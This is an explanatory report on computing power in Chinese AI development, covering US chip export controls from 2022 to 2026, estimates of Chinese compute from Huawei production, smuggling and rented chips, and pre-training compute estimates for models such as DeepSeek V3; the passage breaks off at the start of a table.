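# Computing Power and Fast Following in Chinese AI Development

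## Chips, export controls and the main developers

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, with far fewer advanced chips than their main American rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States has restricted the sale of such chips to China since October 2022, but the best Chinese models have still trailed the best American ones by only months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favors the restrictions, estimated the gap at six to eight months in the Council's July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Analysts disagree about why the gap in models is small when the gap in chips is large, and part of the disagreement comes from imprecise descriptions of what the chips do.

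### What developers use chips for

Compute is the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models. The word also means the total amount of calculation a task takes, which analysts measure in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

Much of a developer's compute goes into experiments. Before a large training run, researchers test designs, data mixtures and settings on smaller models, and many of these trials yield nothing useful. The model then learns to predict very large amounts of text during pre-training, the most compute-heavy stage. Post-training trains it to reason, carry out tasks and hold a conversation. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference is the running of the finished model to produce answers.

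As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and a token is a short piece of text. Pre-training a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second and might sustain 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 17 days.

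A company with ten thousand H100s could finish this pre-training run in seventeen days, but it also needs those chips for experiments, failed runs, post-training and serving customers. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. If this hypothetical model processes a trillion tokens a day for customers, inference uses as much computation every 60 days as all of pre-training did. It usually takes more chip time than pre-training for the same amount of computation, because processors often sit idle during inference while data arrives from memory. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between developing its next model and serving its current customers, and the cost of one successful training run is a poor measure of how severe that trade-off is.

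McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. (The frontier here is the capability level of the best publicly released models at a given date.) At that rate, a fleet of chips that could complete a frontier run in one month would need more than four months to complete one a year later. McGuire therefore judges a country's position by its aggregate computing power, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips, rather than by its best chip.

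### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export rules. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. At the same time, it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to keep China from making such chips itself. US rules also forbid foreign chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, from producing advanced AI chips for Chinese firms.

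The 2022 threshold covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links and almost the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and set limits on processing power itself and on processing power per unit of chip area, which covered both products. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much weaker processing but plenty of fast memory, making it useful for inference but poor for training.

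BIS then restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. AI chips need this memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Without enough HBM, Chinese factories can produce few working AI chips, however many processors they make.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even the H20 in China, which halted sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for a better one. On December 8, 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. But Beijing kept blocking imports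 for months afterwards, which suggests that it also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

### The rules in December 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 decision law on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, but it now decides case by case for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The exporter must certify that American buyers will not have to wait, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS still applies the presumption of denial to more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

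In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to send controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. As a result, a Chinese firm may have a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

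China also limits its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to apply, stating how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that buyers could use the chips only for training and had to run inference on Chinese ones. Both articles rely on the same reporting by The Information, so they do not confirm each other. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

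The first H200 deliveries were small. They went to ByteDance and the games and messaging company Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. For most of them that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Nvidia's revenue outlook of November 17, 2026 assumes no sales of data-center computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

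Chinese companies have had two other ways to get access to American chips: smuggling them and renting them in foreign data centers. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China. McGuire still described renting as permitted when the H200 decision came, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts it. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. An operator that already supplies that much has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls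 by working remotely through third countries.

The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, and linked data centers count as one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which is clearly useful to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

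The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if exporters report the transactions. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change the text. The rule had been in force for barely two weeks in early December, so every model that Chinese companies had released by then dates from the earlier, looser rules.

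### The developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous abroad in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It publishes unusually detailed technical reports. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family, which ranges from very small to very large models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire called its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at that time. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. ByteDance runs the chatbot Doubao and has kept most of its leading models proprietary. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, works on video and speech as well as text. Meituan, best known for food delivery, entered the field in 2025 with its LongCat models.

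Huawei, a telecommunications company, matters mainly as a supplier of chips. It designs the Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them domestically. Because of export controls, SMIC's equipment is several generations behind TSMC's.

Most of these developers publish open-weight models. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone may download them, adapt them and run the model on their own hardware. Most open-weight models are released without their training data or code. The weights are free to download, but running the model can be expensive. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for an ordinary computer and needs specialized chips in a data center. The leading American models are closed, which means they are available only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Open weights also raise a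 safety concern, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily.

Analysts often describe the Chinese companies as fast followers, meaning that they reach a capability soon after the leader, with help from what the leader has revealed. The term does not imply wrongdoing. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and about four months later DeepSeek released R1, which does the same. The help can range from knowing that an approach works to distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. American companies accuse several Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service.

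### Three questions in one argument

Public debate about the controls tends to conflate several questions. Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a stake, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the companies that would receive the chips. Huang's argument is about who will sell chips in future, so it could be right regardless of how the shortage affects Chinese models today.

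Beijing's decision to allow imports of some H200 chips, despite its policy of self-sufficiency, suggests that the chip shortage is slowing Chinese developers. Confirming this would require knowing what they would have built with more chips.

Compute does not necessarily determine the size of the capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a follower's model that matches it on some measure. A seven-month lag might reflect a lack of chips, but it might equally reflect the time it takes to work out what a leader has done, or a difference in how long companies hold back finished models. McGuire takes the K3 release as evidence that China keeps its place only by relying on American technology, and wants tighter export controls. A critic could take the same lag of six to eight months as evidence that four years of controls have achieved little. The lag alone cannot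 show which reading is right, because nobody can observe what it would have been without the controls.

Whether the lag matters depends on what the models are used for. A firm that wants to sort customer complaints may be content with a model as good as the best from several months earlier. An intelligence service looking for flaws in an adversary's software has more reason to want the best model first, because a flaw loses its value once the adversary fixes it. Chips would still matter if the lag fell to zero. With equally good models but a tenth of the computing power, China could run only about a tenth as many copies.

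## How many AI chips China can use

No government or company publishes how much compute Chinese developers can use, so analysts estimate it. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than 10% of the American total. Much of the difference comes from whether they count only the chips Huawei makes, all the chips in China, or every chip Chinese developers can use, including those they rent abroad.

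### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, because a new Nvidia chip does several times the work of a Chinese one. They divide each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, usually comparing speeds on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at up to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100.

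Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, applied this method to both companies' 2026 production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. About 1.07 million of the chips are Ascend 950s, which count as half an H100 each and add up to roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 430,000 are Ascend 910Cs, an older model that counts as a little over three-quarters of an H100.

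Over the same year Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips, mostly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. These average almost four H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips, and each has on average about 6.6 times the performance on paper, which multiplies to a gap of about 26 times.

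Even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's computing power at no more than 6% of Nvidia's. Outsiders know little about Huawei's factories, and estimates of how many chips they make vary widely. For 2025, McGuire found estimates ranging from 200,000 chips, the US Commerce Department's figure, to 400,000, and he treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now puts 2025 production at 800,000. But the ratio to Nvidia depends surprisingly little on which estimate is right. When McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, he got under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, and when he assumed two million, he got 4% to 5%.

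The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lower estimate, which Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute. It estimates Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million it estimates for the United States. The American figure covers all production, not just Nvidia's.

Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by peak speed, but its fast memory arguably makes it better at inference, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The same conversion probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because programmers find Huawei's CANN software much harder to work with than Nvidia's CUDA and so get less of the advertised speed out of the hardware.

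The 4% figure compares one year's output of two manufacturers, not the compute available to two countries. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, American developers also use chips that Google and Amazon design, and Chinese developers use many chips that Huawei did not make.

### Why Huawei cannot make more

SMIC makes Huawei's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SMIC's first difficulty is lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the most advanced machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC gets finer lines from its older machines by printing a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin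 chips.

With half the transistor density, Huawei could still match a rival chip by using twice as much silicon. But defects are scattered across every silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If a wafer has D defects per square millimeter, roughly e^(−DA) of dies with area A will work. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density.

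This probably explains why Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is weaker on paper than the older 910C. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in the phone example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work, so the smaller design would roughly double the usable share of each wafer. SMIC's actual yields are uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% for SMIC and of 90% for TSMC on comparable processes.

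Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because TSMC made many of them. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, despite the export controls. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Epoch AI describes as a shell company for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910 series. If so, the smaller 950 is a better guide to what China can manufacture by itself.

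In 2026, Huawei has a greater shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than of logic dies. China's largest memory company, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from these two suppliers. Nvidia's chips also provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would therefore produce nearly 200 times as much compute (73 × 2.7).

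The actual gap is about 25-fold because Huawei has found other memory. Epoch AI's median estimate divides the 1.5 million chips as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

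Chinese companies built up the stockpile in late 2024, just before the United States restricted HBM. It came to roughly 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and a 910C uses eight. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. The smuggling estimates are much weaker because they rest on unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. But even if Huawei smuggled no HBM in 2026, it would lose only the 80,000 chips in the last row.

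Half of the year's chips, the 950PRs, probably contain no HBM. They appear to use something closer to the cheap, low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT can already make in large amounts. The evidence for this is indirect. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM, and the advertised bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second, is half that of the 910C.

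Huawei sells the 950PR, a chip with slow memory, for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once. Slow memory does little harm there because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. For each token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory again, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei therefore saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor as the 950PR and two and a half times the bandwidth.

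CXMT's expansion should ease the shortage. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink to 11-fold in 2028, although each Nvidia chip will be further ahead in performance by then.

### The Horinger data center

Analysts use satellite images to check whether the chips are running, which production estimates cannot show. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks each building at one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The analysts first work out how much heat each building's cooling equipment can remove, which gives the power that the computers inside can draw. They then look for signs of use, such as colored streaks in the images, which mean that the fans on the cooling towers are spinning. Streaks were visible on one building in June 2025 and on a second, with cars outside it, in May 2026. By August, a third building also showed signs of use.

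The site has three buildings in operation, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The last figure involves the most guesswork because the chips can't be seen from outside. Epoch AI infers the chip models, mainly the Ascend 910B and 910C, from what Huawei was making at the time. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

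On November 12, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Horinger at roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which puts Horinger at 5.5% of its capacity.

Developers care about the size of single sites because a large training run works best with all its chips in one place. But Horinger is a poor measure of China's total compute. It holds less than a tenth of the compute that Huawei produces in a year, and the rest is spread over many sites and owners.

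### Imports, smuggling and rented compute

ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese developers could use, mostly from chips acquired up to the end of 2025. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with these parts and 90% ranges:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
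| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents in the first row. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but these are so weak that they equal only about 70,000 H100s. Cambricon sold 170,000 chips, equal to 44,000 H100s. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and several smaller companies make up the rest. All of them compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so if Cambricon makes more chips, Huawei may make slightly fewer.

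Legal imports are the best documented because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. These make up about half of the row's total, even though each counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

The row leaves out the H200s that began to arrive in 2026. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in would provide almost a quarter as much processing power as Huawei's output for the year. They would also be easier to use than Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that H200s come close to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on many inference tasks, and that an H200 training cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally capable Blackwell one.

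#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. The paper uses two methods. The first uses evidence from the export side, adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

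The known smuggling allegations come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all the missing chips reached China. Epoch AI allows for that, then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling.

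How far to scale up from the number of detected chips is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, most likely about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The export-side method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the dealer method gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. A single indictment can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

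Smuggled chips may also be harder to use than legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and a large cluster always has some chips that need repair. It is unclear how well Chinese engineers manage without the manufacturer's help.

#### Rented chips

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. Most Chinese companies could legally rent chips until the new rule of November 2026, and they did so openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centers in Southeast Asia.

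Other deals are harder to spot. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance rented chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in the filings for its American stock market listing. The customer was a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Searching such filings for the names of Chinese companies would have missed the deal.

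*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets a lower and an upper limit on the amount. The lower limit is the total of rentals already reported in the press, about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts those that went to China or to companies that do not rent out chips, those that cloud companies set aside for leading American labs, and other deductions. This leaves about 9 million. Chinese customers can have rented only part of these, and King thinks the true figure is near the lower limit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026.

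Chinese developers seem able to train large models on rented chips abroad, although Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data so far. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so their distance from an engineer in Beijing hardly matters. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their models in Southeast Asia. A reader of the article pointed out that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle than distance.

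### The national total

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve its users. He also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand. But Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

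ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China can also be checked against a Chinese official's speech. According to a comment below ChinaTalk's first article, the official said China had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 reaches 0.989 petaFLOP per second, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's three domestic rows. If the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only half as many H100s, and the two figures would no longer agree.

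Even 2.8 million is fewer than some individual American companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts almost 4 million H100-equivalents in Google's own TPU chips alone. For the two countries as a whole, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* puts it at about 8 to 1 overall and about 10 to 1 between the five leading labs of each country.

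These ratios are much smaller than the 25 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei because Chinese companies get much of their compute from Nvidia, whether they buy, smuggle or rent it. Washington can therefore change the national ratio more easily than the ratio between the two manufacturers. Over a third of the chips in ChinaTalk's total are rented, which the November 2026 rule now restricts.

### Large linked systems and cheap power

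Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with 6,912 optical modules carrying data between them, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Nvidia's comparable system puts 72 chips in a single rack. Based on the chip speeds Blablová and Rahman list, the CloudMatrix can perform about 289,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 72 of Nvidia's B200s can perform about 162,000 trillion. Huawei's system therefore has about 1.8 times the theoretical speed but uses more than five times as many chips.

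All 384 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time, though that speed is less than half of Nvidia's. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip has fewer to store and run. The messages between chips are then very small, so the slower links matter less.

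However, linking chips does not increase their number. If Huawei put every 910C it makes in 2026 into CloudMatrix systems, it would have about 1,100 of them. McGuire calculates that even under his most aggressive assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

The approach also becomes harder as the systems grow. Huawei's next product, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to link 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data between distant chips must pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but does not publish the speeds between distant chips, so Epoch AI cannot say how well the whole system would perform.

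*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies. The comparison depends on the workload, though. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's best chip may therefore be good value for decoding, which depends mostly on memory, for customers who can get one.

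The 910C also does about half as many operations per unit of energy as the B200, so it needs about twice as much electricity for the same work. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap in AI. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, makes the stronger claim in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that electricity may be one of the factors that decide the race. Li visited the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a system of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and reports that it could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for AI output if used only for inference.

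One version of the argument about power is that cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips. The Horinger figures allow a rough test. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, which is about $16,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Each H100-equivalent draws 2.1 kilowatts, or about 18,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even free electricity would cut the total by less than a tenth, or slightly more once cooling is included, so it could not make up for hardware that costs twice as much for the same work. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* similarly finds American data centers much more cost-efficient. It adds that unrestricted Chinese access to the H200 would make the contest in raw performance extremely close, which also suggests that chips matter more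 than power.

The other version is about the quantity of electricity. American companies could run short of the power they need to use their chips while China still has plenty. This could become important, but it is not the situation in 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States and just over 24 in China. These totals include data centers not used for AI, and published figures for China differ by a factor of 15. If the count is roughly right, China has more than 40% as much data center capacity as the United States but perhaps a ninth as much AI compute. Chinese operators seem to have buildings and power to spare, and about a quarter of the racks in the Horinger development zone are reportedly empty.

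## What training records show

The technical reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish with their models are the best evidence of what developers can build with their chips, something chip counts do not show. The reports usually give a model's size and often the amount of text it was trained on. When a report gives both, an outsider can estimate the computation used in pre-training.

### The compute formula

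The estimate uses the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Most leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

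The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and to choose which parameters to use. It also doesn't give training time or cost, which depend on how much of a chip's peak speed the developer achieves. Cunningham (2026) treats the formula's results as order-of-magnitude estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. Post-training and experiments need separate estimates, but developers rarely publish enough information to make them.

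### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or 54 days on the whole cluster. To finish in that time, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers and 17% of its peak on 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for most of its arithmetic. Well-run clusters often reach these percentages, so the reported hours are plausible.

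Training V3 on longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, which is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the successful run alone. DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. Buying 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million, at an assumed $30,000 each.

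DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. It made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and later put the additional cost at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier trials of its methods on a smaller model, which DeepSeek said it ran on A100 chips.

A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Investors had assumed that competitive AI required enormous spending on chips, and a Chinese company with limited access to them seemed to have built a competitive model for under $6 million. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), technical commentators credited R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning and good engineering under export controls.

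It is fairer to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of another single training run than with the total budgets of American labs, as many people did, because those budgets also cover staff, experiments and data centers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who supports the export controls, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On those figures, DeepSeek's model cost several times less and came out six months later. This is a real gain in efficiency, but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

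US agencies have since challenged the figure on other grounds. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports their claim that DeepSeek could understate its costs because it had trained on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, the number of chip-hours could still be right, but DeepSeek would have benefited from computation that an American company had paid for.

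In November 2025, people claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for a similar sum, $4.6 million. Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025) reports that Yang, Moonshot's co-founder, called the figure unofficial and said research and experiments made the cost hard to state. The figure looks like an estimate of the final run alone. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the underlying model, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot also used H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s and the same $2 per GPU-hour, K2's pre-training would have cost $4.8 million.

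### Larger runs in 2026

DeepSeek has published less about the hardware behind V4, which it previewed in April 2026. The pre-training chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the data and training settings, but not how many chips the company used, for how long or at what cost. The larger version, V4-Pro, took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. The V3 cluster would have needed more than five months for that training run at its old speed, so DeepSeek probably used a bigger one.

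The formula gives these estimates for the main models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
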